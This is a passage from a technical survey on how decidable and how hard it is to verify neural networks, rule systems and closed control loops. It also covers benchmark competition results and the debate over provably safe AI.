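They first show that verification queries can express the logarithm. For $x \ge 1$, NLReLU of $x - 1$ is $\ln x$. For $x$ between 0 and 1,

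$$\ln x = \sigma^{-1}(x) - 2\tanh^{-1}(x) + \mathrm{NLReLU}(x).$$

A query can express the inverse of a sigmoid by requiring that some number $a$ satisfy $\sigma(a) = x$. The exponential can be defined in the same way, as the inverse of the logarithm. Multiplication of positive numbers can be defined using $\ln(ab) = \ln a + \ln b$, and negative numbers need only a few extra cases.

Formulas in Tarski's question can alternate "for all" and "there exists", but verification queries cannot. Isac and colleagues close this gap with a theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie about the function $e^{1/(1+x^2)}$. Any formula built with this function can be mechanically rewritten with "there exists" as its only quantifier, and deciding such formulas is enough to answer Tarski's question.

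The proof depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. It does not rule out that verification is decidable for networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, even if Tarski's logic is undecidable.

Tarski's question has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. The conjecture implies, roughly, that exponentials satisfy no polynomial equations except those that follow from the known laws of exponents. An algorithm needs something like this to recognise that two expressions are equal. Calculating digits can only prove that they differ, since expressions that agree to a billion digits may still differ at the next.

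Isac and colleagues cite a proof that real arithmetic with the exponential function, sine and the constants $\log 2$ and $\pi$ is undecidable. Because sine is periodic, a formula can define the integers as the solutions of $\sin(\pi x) = 0$. Integer arithmetic with multiplication is undecidable, so this logic is too. The argument requires an unbounded range, so it doesn't apply to a sine neuron whose input is bounded.

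### Allowing a small error

The obstacle is testing exact equality, so an algorithm becomes possible if it is allowed to answer wrongly when the output is very close to the limit.

Suppose we want to check that a network's output stays below a limit. The network has one input between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most 2 per unit of input. We evaluate it at the 100 points 0.005, 0.015, and so on up to 0.995. Every input is within 0.005 of one of these points, so the highest value we find is within 0.01 of the true maximum. If that value is more than 0.01 below the limit, we report that the property holds. Otherwise, we report that some input comes within 0.01 of violating it. The property may still hold in that case, but we never report that it holds when it doesn't. We only need to calculate the sigmoids to a few more digits than the tolerance.

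With five inputs, the same grid could need $100^5$ points or more, so real tools use bounds and splitting instead. The tolerance also guarantees that these tools finish, just as repeatedly halving the input ranges of the max network could prove a limit of 1.01 but never a limit of 1.

Ivanov and colleagues describe a version of this idea called δ-decidability, in which an algorithm may relax every constraint by a small number δ. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding a network's highest output to within a tolerance ε is NP-complete for every activation function with a limited slope, including both sigmoid and ReLU.

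That result concerns a single output, while many properties combine several conditions. Isac and colleagues add neurons that merge the conditions into one score. If $s$ and $t$ are each non-negative exactly when their own condition holds, then

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(-s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$$

is non-negative exactly when both hold. A tolerance of 0.01 then applies to this score, so $s$ and $t$ should be in comparable units. If one is in feet and the other in radians, the same tolerance is negligible for the first and more than half a degree for the second.

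### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each item. Bollig proves that no algorithm can determine, for every such network with ReLU neurons in its state, whether some input sequence produces an output of at least ½. The sequence may have any length, and its items come from a finite alphabet.

The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each letter stands for a pair of bit strings:

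| Letter | Top string | Bottom string |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 11 |
| b | 110 | 10 |

The question is whether some sequence of letters gives the same string on the top and bottom. Here "ab" does, because it gives 1110 on both. No algorithm can answer this question for every list of pairs.

A recurrent network can compare the top and bottom strings. It stores the top string as a number $p$, which starts at 0, and appending a bit $u$ changes $p$ to $(p+u)/2$. Appending "1" gives $(p+1)/2$, and appending "110" gives $(p+3)/8$. After "ab", $p$ is 7/16. The network stores the bottom string as $q$ in the same way, and $q$ also ends at 7/16. If every string in the table starts with 1, as we can always arrange, then $p = q$ exactly when the two strings are the same.

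Each letter needs its own update, but the network's weights are fixed. The network solves this with a separate neuron for each letter. The top row's neuron for "a" computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{p+1}{2} + x_a - 1\big),$$

where $x_a$ is 1 if the current letter is "a" and 0 otherwise. For any other letter the expression is at most zero, so the neuron outputs 0. The new $p$ is the sum of the top row's neurons.

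If the network outputs $p - q$, some sequence brings the output to exactly 0 only if the correspondence problem has a solution. An algorithm that decides whether a network can output exactly 0 would therefore also solve the correspondence problem. Bollig's full proof replaces $p$ and $q$ with probabilities in a randomised automaton and also covers the conditions "at least ½" and "more than ½".

The construction needs sequences of unlimited length and numbers with unlimited digits, since each letter adds digits to $p$. If the sequence has at most $n$ items, we can chain $n$ copies of the network into one feed-forward ReLU network and verify the combined network. If the state neurons output only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states, and a search through them always ends.

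For sequences of unlimited length, an engineer can look for an invariant, a condition on the state that is true at the start and that every update preserves. In the network above, "$p$ is between 0 and 1" is an invariant. A solver can prove this with one query about a single update, so the condition holds after every sequence. A useful invariant may not exist, and if one does, the engineer may not find it.

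### Graph networks

A graph network stores numbers at each node of a graph, such as a power grid, and repeatedly updates each node using the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The same weights work for a graph of any size. Isac and colleagues report that verification is undecidable for some models of graph networks.

On a fixed graph, the sums in a graph neural network are linear and the whole computation is an ordinary feed-forward network, so the methods for ReLU networks apply. Limiting the number of nodes also makes the problem decidable for such networks, since there are then only finitely many graphs. But ten numbered nodes allow $2^{45}$ graphs, about 35 trillion, so it is better to represent each possible connection with a true-or-false variable than to check the graphs one by one.

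A property of a single node's value can sometimes be decided for graphs of every size. For example, after two rounds of updates, a node's value depends only on nodes at most two steps away. If no node has more than three neighbours, there are at most ten of these, including the node itself, and the property can be decided.

### Transformers

Transformers use attention, which scores every position in a text at each position and combines the values of the scored positions, with more weight on those with higher scores. Real transformers usually calculate the weights with softmax, which uses exponentials. Theoretical work often uses hardmax, which divides all the weight among the positions with the highest score.

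*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts, as a spam filter does, accepts any text at all. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) examines the same question for a model in which each position takes its value from a single other position. The answer depends on the precision of the numbers and the length of the text.

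| Model | Text length | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, unlimited precision | Any | Undecidable |
| Hardmax, number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | Any | Undecidable |
| Either of the above | At most $n$ | NP-complete, measured against $n$ |
| Softmax or hardmax, fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | Any | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | Any | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
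| Attention to a single position | Any | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" answer may be exponentially long. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with exponential memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that, under standard assumptions, an EXPSPACE-complete problem takes at least doubly exponential time.

The undecidability proof uses a tiling problem. Given some types of square tile and rules about which types may be neighbours, the problem is to decide whether tiles can fill a triangle with rows of one, two, three and more tiles, where the first and last tiles in the triangle have given types. No algorithm can decide this for every set of rules, because successive rows can represent successive steps of a computer program. Sälzer and colleagues write the triangle as a text, row by row, and build a transformer that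 accepts the text only if it follows the rules. For each tile, one attention head reads the next tile in the text, and another reads the tile in the same column of the next row. That tile is $i+1$ places further on for a tile in row $i$, counting rows from zero. A last layer collects any violations.

The transformer has to number the positions exactly to find the right tile. A number of bits that grows logarithmically with the text's length is enough, so the problem in the second row of the table is undecidable too. With a fixed number of bits, the transformer eventually runs out of position numbers and can no longer tell distant positions apart, so any sufficiently long accepted text contains a part that can be cut without changing the result. If the transformer accepts any text, it therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, and searching all texts up to that length decides whether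 it accepts any.

Bergsträßer and colleagues build transformers that count up to $2^{2^N}$ but grow only polynomially in size with $N$. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be doubly exponentially long. These transformers can restrict attention to earlier or later positions, which the model of Sälzer and colleagues does not allow, and this probably explains the higher complexity. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that checking whether two of these transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete.

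Sälzer and colleagues proved undecidability only for transformers that use hardmax and read a text once. They left softmax open. The original transformer design has a second part that generates text and reads its own output. With unlimited precision and output length, this design can carry out any computation, so almost every question about it is undecidable.

A deployed language model accepts a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words), so the row for texts of at most $n$ tokens applies more closely. A counterexample is a short text that anyone can run through the model, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one.

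If the numbers that represent the words can change slightly, softmax attention applies the exponential function to products of variables, even when the text length is fixed. An exact answer then requires real arithmetic with exponentials, as it does for deep sigmoid networks.

### Quantised networks

A quantised network calculates with whole numbers of a fixed size, such as 8 bits, so it has finitely many possible inputs and verification is decidable. Five 8-bit inputs have $2^{40}$ combinations, which a computer can test in under two weeks at a million per second. A greyscale image with 784 pixels of 8 bits each has $2^{6272}$ possible values, too many to test this way.

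Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the property is written in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits and to overflow. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes all of NP and is probably larger, so quantised networks look harder to verify than ReLU networks over real numbers.

Ordinary queries about a network with 8-bit numbers are still in NP, because counterexamples are short and can be checked by running the network on them. A harder problem would need counterexamples far longer than the query. Bit-vector logic allows these because a query can declare a million-bit number by writing its width as "1000000", which takes only seven digits.

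### Rule systems

The rules for the vehicle in the earlier sections map facts to commands in one step. Many rule engines instead keep a working memory, and each rule that fires may change it and so trigger other rules. Consider a memory that holds one whole number and these two rules:

1. If the number is even, halve it.
2. If the number is odd and greater than 1, triple it and add 1.

Starting at 6, the engine goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 and stops at 1. Nobody knows whether it stops for every positive starting number.

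No algorithm can answer such questions for all rule systems, because rules with two unlimited counters can simulate any program, as Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s. The rules only need to add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero, as in "if the mode is 3 and counter A is above zero, subtract 1 from A and switch to mode 5". Safety properties are undecidable for the same reason. If we add a rule that brakes and accelerates at the same time once the simulated program has stopped, the conflict occurs exactly if the program stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

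A recursive rule uses its own conclusion as a condition, such as "station $x$ is connected to $z$ if $x$ is connected to $y$ and there is track from $y$ to $z$". Evaluating recursive rules always ends if no rule can create new objects. With 100 stations, for example, the engine can derive at most 10,000 connections. Datalog, a rule language for databases, doesn't let rules create new objects, so its programs always stop.

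It is undecidable whether two Datalog programs give the same results on every possible database. Datalog rules can imitate a grammar whose letters are the labels on track sections. Two stations are then connected exactly when the labels along some route between them form a string that the grammar allows. Two such programs agree on every database exactly when their grammars allow the same strings, and no algorithm can decide this for all grammars. If the network of stations is fixed, we can run both programs on it and compare the results.

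Designers of rule systems can usually avoid these problems by limiting the size of the working memory or forbidding recursion. To prove that an engine stops, they can look for a whole-number quantity that decreases every time a rule fires and never goes below zero. An SMT solver can check this for each rule separately.

### Does Rice's theorem make verification impossible?

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. People sometimes conclude from this that AI cannot be verified, because a neural network is a program and safety is a property of what it computes.

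The theorem is about the class of all programs. Given a program $P$, we can build a new program that first runs $P$ and then behaves like a component known to be safe. If we count a program that never responds as unsafe, the new program is safe exactly when $P$ stops, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops. This construction needs a component that can contain $P$, including any endless loop. A feed-forward network cannot contain such a loop because it performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. Decision procedures for linear properties of ReLU networks exist and are in use.

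The theorem does matter for systems that can run any program, such as rule engines with unlimited memory and recurrent networks with unlimited precision. Even then, it rules out only an algorithm that is right about every system. We can still build a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown", or prove something about one particular system. Turing's proof about his factorial routine came thirteen years after he showed that no algorithm can decide whether arbitrary programs stop.

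### Does it help that real computers are finite?

The opposite argument is that undecidability is irrelevant because every real computer has finite memory. A program on such a machine must eventually stop or repeat a state, so one can answer any question about it by following all its states.

Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a recurrent network whose state has $D$ numbers of $k$ bits is a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states. For 100 numbers of 32 bits, that is about $10^{963}$ states. Because the number of states is finite, verification is guaranteed to produce an answer, but the bound on its running time is too large to be useful in practice.

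Today's verifiers treat a network's inputs as real numbers and do not rely on there being finitely many of them. An ACAS Xu network with five 32-bit inputs has about $10^{48}$ possible inputs, too many to check one at a time.

Undecidability results are useful even for finite machines because they show which general algorithms cannot exist. No algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether a property holds at all sequence lengths and precisions. An engineer therefore has to limit the length or precision, find an invariant, or accept "unknown" as the answer for some networks.

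### Status and workarounds

| Component | Question | Status | Usual workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid network, one hidden layer | Is the output in range for all inputs in a box? | Decidable, doubly exponential time | Bounds and splitting, with a margin |
| Deeper sigmoid or tanh network | Same | Unknown; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true | Same; NP-complete if a small error is allowed |
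| Recurrent ReLU network, exact arithmetic | Does any sequence produce a given output? | Undecidable | Limit the length, or find an invariant |
| Graph network | Does the property hold for graphs of every size? | Undecidable for some models | Fix the graph or limit its size |
| Transformer with hardmax | Does it accept any text of any length? | Undecidable | Limit the length |
| Transformer with a fixed number of bits | Same | Decidable, at least exponential time in the worst case | Limit the length; use incomplete methods |
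| Quantised network | Does a bit-vector property hold? | Decidable, PSPACE-hard | Fix the number of bits and use a SAT or SMT solver |
| Recursive rules that create no new objects | Do two rule bases always agree? | Undecidable | Compare them on a fixed set of objects |
| Rules with unlimited memory | Does the engine stop? Can two commands conflict? | Undecidable | Limit the memory; find a number that falls at each step |

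## Safety requirements about behaviour over time and about the outside world

The properties in the earlier sections concern a single run of a component, in which one input produces one output. A requirement such as "the aircraft never collides" concerns the whole flight, during which the network's advice repeatedly changes how the aircraft moves, and that movement determines the network's next input. A component together with the physical system it controls is called a closed loop, and verifying one requires equations for the physics as well as the network's weights.

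The requirement "recognise every pedestrian" is harder still to verify, because nobody can write it as a formula. Engineers instead verify a narrower property, and readers of the result need to know what that property leaves out.

### Closed loops as hybrid systems

Engineers often model a closed loop as a hybrid system, which mixes continuous change with discrete steps. As Ivanov and colleagues define it, a hybrid system has a finite set of modes, differential equations for each mode, and conditions for switching between modes. In a heated room, for example, the temperature rises in the mode "heater on" and falls in the mode "heater off", and a thermostat switches between them.

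No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it can reach an unsafe state, because continuous motion can carry out computation. A variable $x$ can store a counter's value $n$ as $2^{-n}$, so halving $x$ adds 1 to the counter. If $x$ falls at speed 2 while $y$ rises from 0 at speed 1, then $y$ equals half the original $x$ when $x$ reaches 0. Two such counters can simulate any program, as in the rule systems of the previous section. The undecidability comes from the physics, so it remains even if the controller is an ordinary ReLU network.

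Particular hybrid systems can still be analysed, and Ivanov and colleagues found a way to include sigmoid networks. For a neuron with input $z$, the function $g(t) = \sigma(tz)$ satisfies

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = z\,g\,(1 - g), \qquad g(0) = \tfrac12, \qquad g(1) = \sigma(z).$$

Letting $g$ evolve for one unit of artificial time therefore computes the neuron. A network with $L$ layers of $N$ neurons becomes a hybrid system with $L+1$ modes and $2N$ variables, and an existing tool can analyse it together with the physics. Ivanov and colleagues used this method to verify one network that drives an underpowered car up a hill and another that flies a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles.

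### A vehicle that follows another

A small loop shows how verifiers get around the undecidability. A vehicle drives at speed $v$, in metres per second, with a gap of $d$ metres to the vehicle in front. Once a second, its controller chooses a new speed $v'$, and the gap becomes $d'$:

$$v' = \max\big(v - 1,\; \min(v + 1,\; d/10,\; 10)\big), \qquad d' = d - v' + w$$

The controller's target speed is a tenth of the gap, up to a limit of 10, but it can change the speed by at most 1 each second. A small ReLU network can compute this rule exactly. The vehicle in front covers a distance $w$ each second, which can be any non-negative number because we assume that this vehicle never reverses. The requirement is that $d$ never falls below 0.

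### Reachable sets over a bounded time

One option is to require that the loop avoid unsafe states for the next $T$ seconds rather than forever. The verifier computes a set that contains every state the loop can be in after one step, then another for two steps, and so on up to the time limit. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe for $T$ seconds.

The sets are relaxations, and their errors build up. Suppose the vehicle in front stands still and we track only the lowest and highest values of the speed and the gap.

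| Time | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9 to 10 | 50 to 60 |
| 1 s | 8 to 9 | 41 to 52 |
| 4 s | 5 to 6 | 20 to 34 |
| 8 s | 1 to 2.5 | 5.5 to 24 |
| 11 s | 0.1 to 2.3 | −1.6 to 23.1 |

After 11 seconds, the computed set includes collisions, although no vehicle that starts in this range ever collides. This happens because the calculation combines the smallest gap with the highest speed, whereas in the real loop only vehicles with a large gap still drive at 2.3 metres per second.

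Practical tools use shapes that preserve some of the links between variables, and split the starting set into smaller pieces. If the physics is piecewise linear, we can also chain copies of the network and the equations, as with recurrent networks, and give the result to an exact verifier. With any of these methods, a proof for the first 20 seconds does not cover later times.

### Answers up to a tolerance

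Another replacement allows a small numerical error. The δ-decidability described earlier for sigmoid networks also holds for a large class of hybrid systems, so an algorithm can report either that the system is safe or that a slightly relaxed version is unsafe. In practice, such tools also limit the time and the number of mode switches they analyze.

A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, 45 metres from a stationary obstacle, slows to 9 metres per second, then 8, then 7 and so on. It stops after exactly 45 metres, with a gap of 0. This satisfies the requirement, but with a tolerance of one centimetre the tool may report a collision, though a designer would want a larger gap anyway.

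### Invariants

An invariant avoids the time limit. We look for a function $V$ of the state such that $V \le 0$ describes a set of states that the loop can't leave. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the two conditions as

$$\forall x\,\big(V(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow h(x) \le 0\big), \qquad \forall x\,\big(V(x) \le 0 \Rightarrow V(f(x)) \le 0\big).$$

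Here $h(x) \le 0$ means that the state $x$ is safe, and $f(x)$ is the state one step later, with the controller in the loop. If the loop starts with $V \le 0$, then by induction $V \le 0$ at every later step, so the loop is always safe. The solver runs two queries, neither of which uses a time variable. One searches for a state with $V(x) \le 0$ and $h(x) > 0$, and the other for a state with $V(x) \le 0$ and $V(f(x)) > 0$.

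For the vehicle, $V = 9v - d$ works, with speeds between 0 and 10. The set $V \le 0$ contains the states whose gap is at least nine times the speed, so none of them is a collision. For the condition about the next step there are two cases:

- If the vehicle brakes fully, then $v' = v - 1$ and $d' \ge 9v - (v - 1) = 8v + 1$. This is at least $9v'$ whenever $v \le 10$.
- Otherwise $v' \le d/10$, so $d' \ge 10v' - v' = 9v'$.

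The vehicle therefore never collides if it starts with $d \ge 9v$, whatever the vehicle in front does short of reversing.

A failed check may only mean that we need a different $V$. For example, every state with $d \ge 4.5v$ is safe for ever, but $V = 4.5v - d$ fails the check. From a speed of 10 and a gap of 45, the vehicle moves to a speed of 9 and a gap of 36, which is less than 4.5 times 9. The solver returns this state as a counterexample, although no collision follows from it. Yang and colleagues present the two conditions as necessary and sufficient. They are necessary for the largest set of states that stay safe, but not for every smaller set, as this example shows.

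The largest safe set for this vehicle comes from its exact stopping distance:

$$V(d, v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-2) + \dots + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-9) - d$$

This function is itself a small ReLU network. For more complicated systems, nobody can write such a function by hand, so people train networks to find one.

### Learned certificates and the cersyve benchmark

A trained $V$ is an approximation, so it usually violates the conditions somewhere. Yang and colleagues train it in three stages. They first fit a network to a recursive equation for the worst future value of $h$. Next, they search for counterexamples in batches and train the network on them. When this search finds no more, they switch to an exact mixed-integer solver and train on each counterexample it finds, until it proves both conditions.

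The stages address different problems. Counterexamples are very sparse when there are many state variables, so sampling misses them. The exact solver is slow. It took more than two hours on an ordinary computer for one fairly small network and a system with four state variables. Training on counterexamples also tends to shrink the set $V \le 0$, since it is easier to keep the system in a smaller set. In some experiments the set disappeared. An empty set satisfies both conditions, just as any network satisfies a property with an empty region, so anyone who receives such a certificate should check how much of the state space it covers.

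Their benchmark, cersyve, has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task comes with two versions of $V$, one from the first stage and one fine-tuned. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved twelve instances at VNN-COMP 2025, six with proofs and six with counterexamples, while PyRAT found six counterexamples but only two proofs. CORA matched α,β-CROWN's six proofs, but it gave one wrong or unsupported answer, and the penalty made its score negative.

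These queries require the physics, the controller and the safety condition to be piecewise linear, and Yang and colleagues leave other cases for future work. A network can approximate physics that is not piecewise linear, but the proof then applies only to the approximation. Ivanov and colleagues objected in 2018 that it is unclear how properties of such an approximation relate to the real system. One answer is to bound the approximation error by some $\varepsilon$, which requires a separate proof, and then prove that $V$ stays at or below zero for every next state within $\varepsilon$ of the predicted one.

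The vehicle's proof covers whole seconds. In continuous time, a barrier function plays the role of the invariant. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) defines it with the opposite sign, so that the safe set is $B \ge 0$. The system can leave this set only through its boundary, where $B = 0$, so it is enough to prove that $B$ does not decrease there:

$$B(x) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \nabla B(x) \cdot \dot{x} \ge 0$$

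The gradient $\nabla B$ gives the slope of $B$ in each direction, and $\dot{x}$ is the velocity of the state. A ReLU network has kinks, where no gradient exists. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) criticises earlier work that set the slope of ReLU to 0 or 1 at the kink, because this does not rigorously prove that the system stays in the set. A correct earlier method examined every combination of linear pieces that meet on the boundary, and listing these combinations was its most computationally intensive step.

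An invariant proves that something bad never happens. To prove that something good eventually happens, we need a function that falls by at least a fixed amount at each step and cannot go below zero, like the number that falls each time a rule fires. Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles, apply a similar idea. Some requirements set a deadline instead. In Bollig's example, whenever a variable reaches a threshold, it must fall back below that threshold in the near future. If "the near future" means five steps, five chained copies of the loop are enough to check this.

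### What the 2026 ARCH competition verified

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for hybrid systems, has a category for control loops with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes how four tools handled twelve benchmarks. All the requirements have a time limit. The table lists the tools that proved or refuted each requirement for the full set of starting states.

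| System | Time limit | Proved by | Refuted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | All four | – |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 20 s or 5 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach; immrax for two | – |
| Unicycle | 10 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | – |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | immrax, for a changed loop |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | – |
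| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 0.4 s | – | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Airplane | 2 s | – | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Attitude control | 3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | Unclear for immrax |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary controller | 6 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach | – |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 6 s | All four | – |
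| Vertical collision avoidance | 10 steps | Only for fixed pilot behaviour | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, for some starting climb rates |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | – | – |
| Pole on a cart | 10 s | – | – |

For attitude control, the report's results table marks the requirement as violated for immrax, but its text describes immrax as having verified it.

The timing of a control loop can affect whether the system meets a requirement, even when the network stays the same. In the single pendulum benchmark, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. The tool immrax can only handle a controller that reacts continuously, and in that version the pendulum enters the required range too late. A proof for one control period should therefore not be reused for another.

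Under the collision-avoidance requirement, the aircraft must stay clear of the intruder for every acceleration the pilot may choose. The tools instead checked two fixed strategies, in which the pilot always takes the middle option or always takes the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Both strategies are safe at the gentlest of the four initial climb rates, but this doesn't prove that every mixture of choices is safe. For each of the other three rates, the tools found an unsafe strategy, which is enough to refute the full requirement.

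The docking problem has remained unsolved for years. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft through square roots. The small margin probably contributes too, since at the nearest starting point the spacecraft may start at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach succeeded when its user halved the range of starting velocities. For the pole on a cart, CORA found a proof after its developers reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume of starting states.

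Training also greatly affects verification time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. The benchmarks and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025. The clearest progress was in speed, as JuliaReach cut one proof from 232 seconds to 66.

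### Requirements about what a camera sees

A closed-loop proof usually assumes that the state, such as the gap $d$ and the speed $v$, is known. In a real vehicle, a network may need to estimate the gap from a camera image. No formula defines which images contain a pedestrian, so researchers use substitute specifications that they can write formally.

Pixel robustness requires the answer for a photo that a person has labelled to stay the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small permitted amount. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests this for a simplified object detector. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the property holds if at least one of the detector's boxes still finds the same object with enough confidence. It does not require the detector to find a second pedestrian in the same picture. It also covers few of the changes that happen on a street. Most of the images it covers are the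 original photo with faint noise. If the pedestrian moves sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge of a dark coat can change by far more than the permitted amount, so the property does not cover the new image.

A generative model of scenes gives the region a physical meaning. In one benchmark, a generator network turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and proves that the estimate stays close to the input distance. Another benchmark puts a generator in front of a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for variations in the scene. Because the generator replaces the camera, the result can become part of a closed-loop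 proof. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It leaves out rain or a pedestrian in a wheelchair if the generator never learned to draw them, and no solver can determine what is missing.

Camera motion can also be calculated from a detailed 3D scan of a room. The moving-camera benchmark allows a hundred-thousandth of a metre of movement, which a car at 30 kilometres per hour covers in about a millionth of a second. Verifying one metre of movement would take 50,000 regions of this size, and the result would still hold only for that room and that direction. The competition version also replaces the motion with a lowest and highest value for each pixel, so most images in the region do not match any camera position.

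For text, the substitute is a box around sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts sentences. The sentence-classification benchmark described earlier uses this approach. Another language model, Vicuna, generated some of the benchmark's variants of each sentence. Nobody proved that the variants keep the sentence's meaning or that the next user's phrasing will fall inside the box, and both depend on language models that the proof doesn't cover.

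In pixel robustness, the meaning of "pedestrian" comes from the person who labelled the photo. In the other substitutes, it comes partly from a generator, a 3D scan or an embedding model, and testing has to establish that this source represents pedestrians accurately enough.

### Requirements with probabilities

Aviation rules often limit how frequently a failure may occur, for example to less than once in a billion hours. A solver that searches for counterexamples cannot check such a limit, because the limit allows some failures. Whether a component meets it depends on how often the inputs that cause failures occur.

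The small network that approximates the larger of two numbers counts as failing if its output exceeds the true maximum by more than 1. For inputs between 0 and 100, the failing inputs form a thin triangle where the second input is small.

| Distribution of the inputs | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Both inputs uniform between 0 and 100 | 3.2% |
| First input uniform, second always 0 | 88% |
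| Second input always above 8 | 0 |

The network and the failures are the same in each row. A claim about failure rates therefore needs a distribution $D$ of inputs and has the form

$$P_{x \sim D}\big(f(x) \text{ is unsafe}\big) \le p.$$

For a camera, $D$ would have to describe how often every possible street scene occurs. Nobody knows this distribution, and it changes with the city and the season.

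If a controller makes ten decisions a second, a limit of one failure in a billion hours allows a failure probability of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ per decision. To show with 95% confidence that the controller meets this limit by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

Even with a known input distribution, computing the exact probability of an unsafe input is harder than finding a counterexample, because it requires accounting for every unsafe input instead of stopping at the first. For propositional formulas, counting the solutions is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably much harder. Counting remains #P-complete even for formulas with two literals per clause, although a fast algorithm can decide whether such a formula has a solution. Similarly, once every neuron in a ReLU network is fixed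 as on or off, linear programming can quickly determine whether the unsafe region is empty, but computing the region's exact volume is #P-hard when the number of inputs can grow. An exact probability would need the volumes for all the on-off patterns.

Estimates are more practical. One kind is the approximate counts for binarised networks described earlier. Another is conformal prediction, used in the probabilistic mode of NNV, which compares new cases with a set of calibration examples. If a new case comes from the same source as 999 calibration examples, the chance that its error is larger than all of theirs is at most 1 in 1,000. Lowering this bound to 1 in a billion would take about a billion examples.

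### Could a general AI system come with a proof?

Some researchers want to extend these methods from controllers to AI systems that act broadly in the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They propose that people state requirements and accept only systems that come with a proof of meeting them. AI would find the proofs, which is difficult. A small program can check a proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. They also hope researchers can extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

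David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a more general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability instead of a certainty.

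In the vehicle example, the world model is the equation for the gap, the specification is $d \ge 0$, and the verifier is the two-case argument. The example also shows the problem critics see. The proof assumes that the vehicle in front never reverses and that the brakes always work. The second assumption is false on ice, so the vehicle may collide even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification also leaves out harm to a cyclist behind the vehicle.

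Andrew Dickson (2024) develops this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what an AI system will cause. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to apply them. He concludes that we can get proofs about rough approximations of the world over short periods, but not strong guarantees against the major threats from AI. Harm is similarly hard to define formally. The rule "Never help anyone make a dangerous virus" would need a formula for which viruses are dangerous and a model of what a reader will do with an answer.

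Part of this objection has good answers. A world model needs to include everything that could happen, but it doesn't have to predict what will. The vehicle's proof assumes only $w \ge 0$ about the traffic ahead, and it holds for every driver who satisfies that assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues allow sets of world models for a similar reason, and they acknowledge that a guarantee is relative to the model. Testing also depends on assumptions about the world, but testers usually leave them unstated. Once an assumption is written down, engineers can measure how often it fails, and a guard can check for failures during operation.

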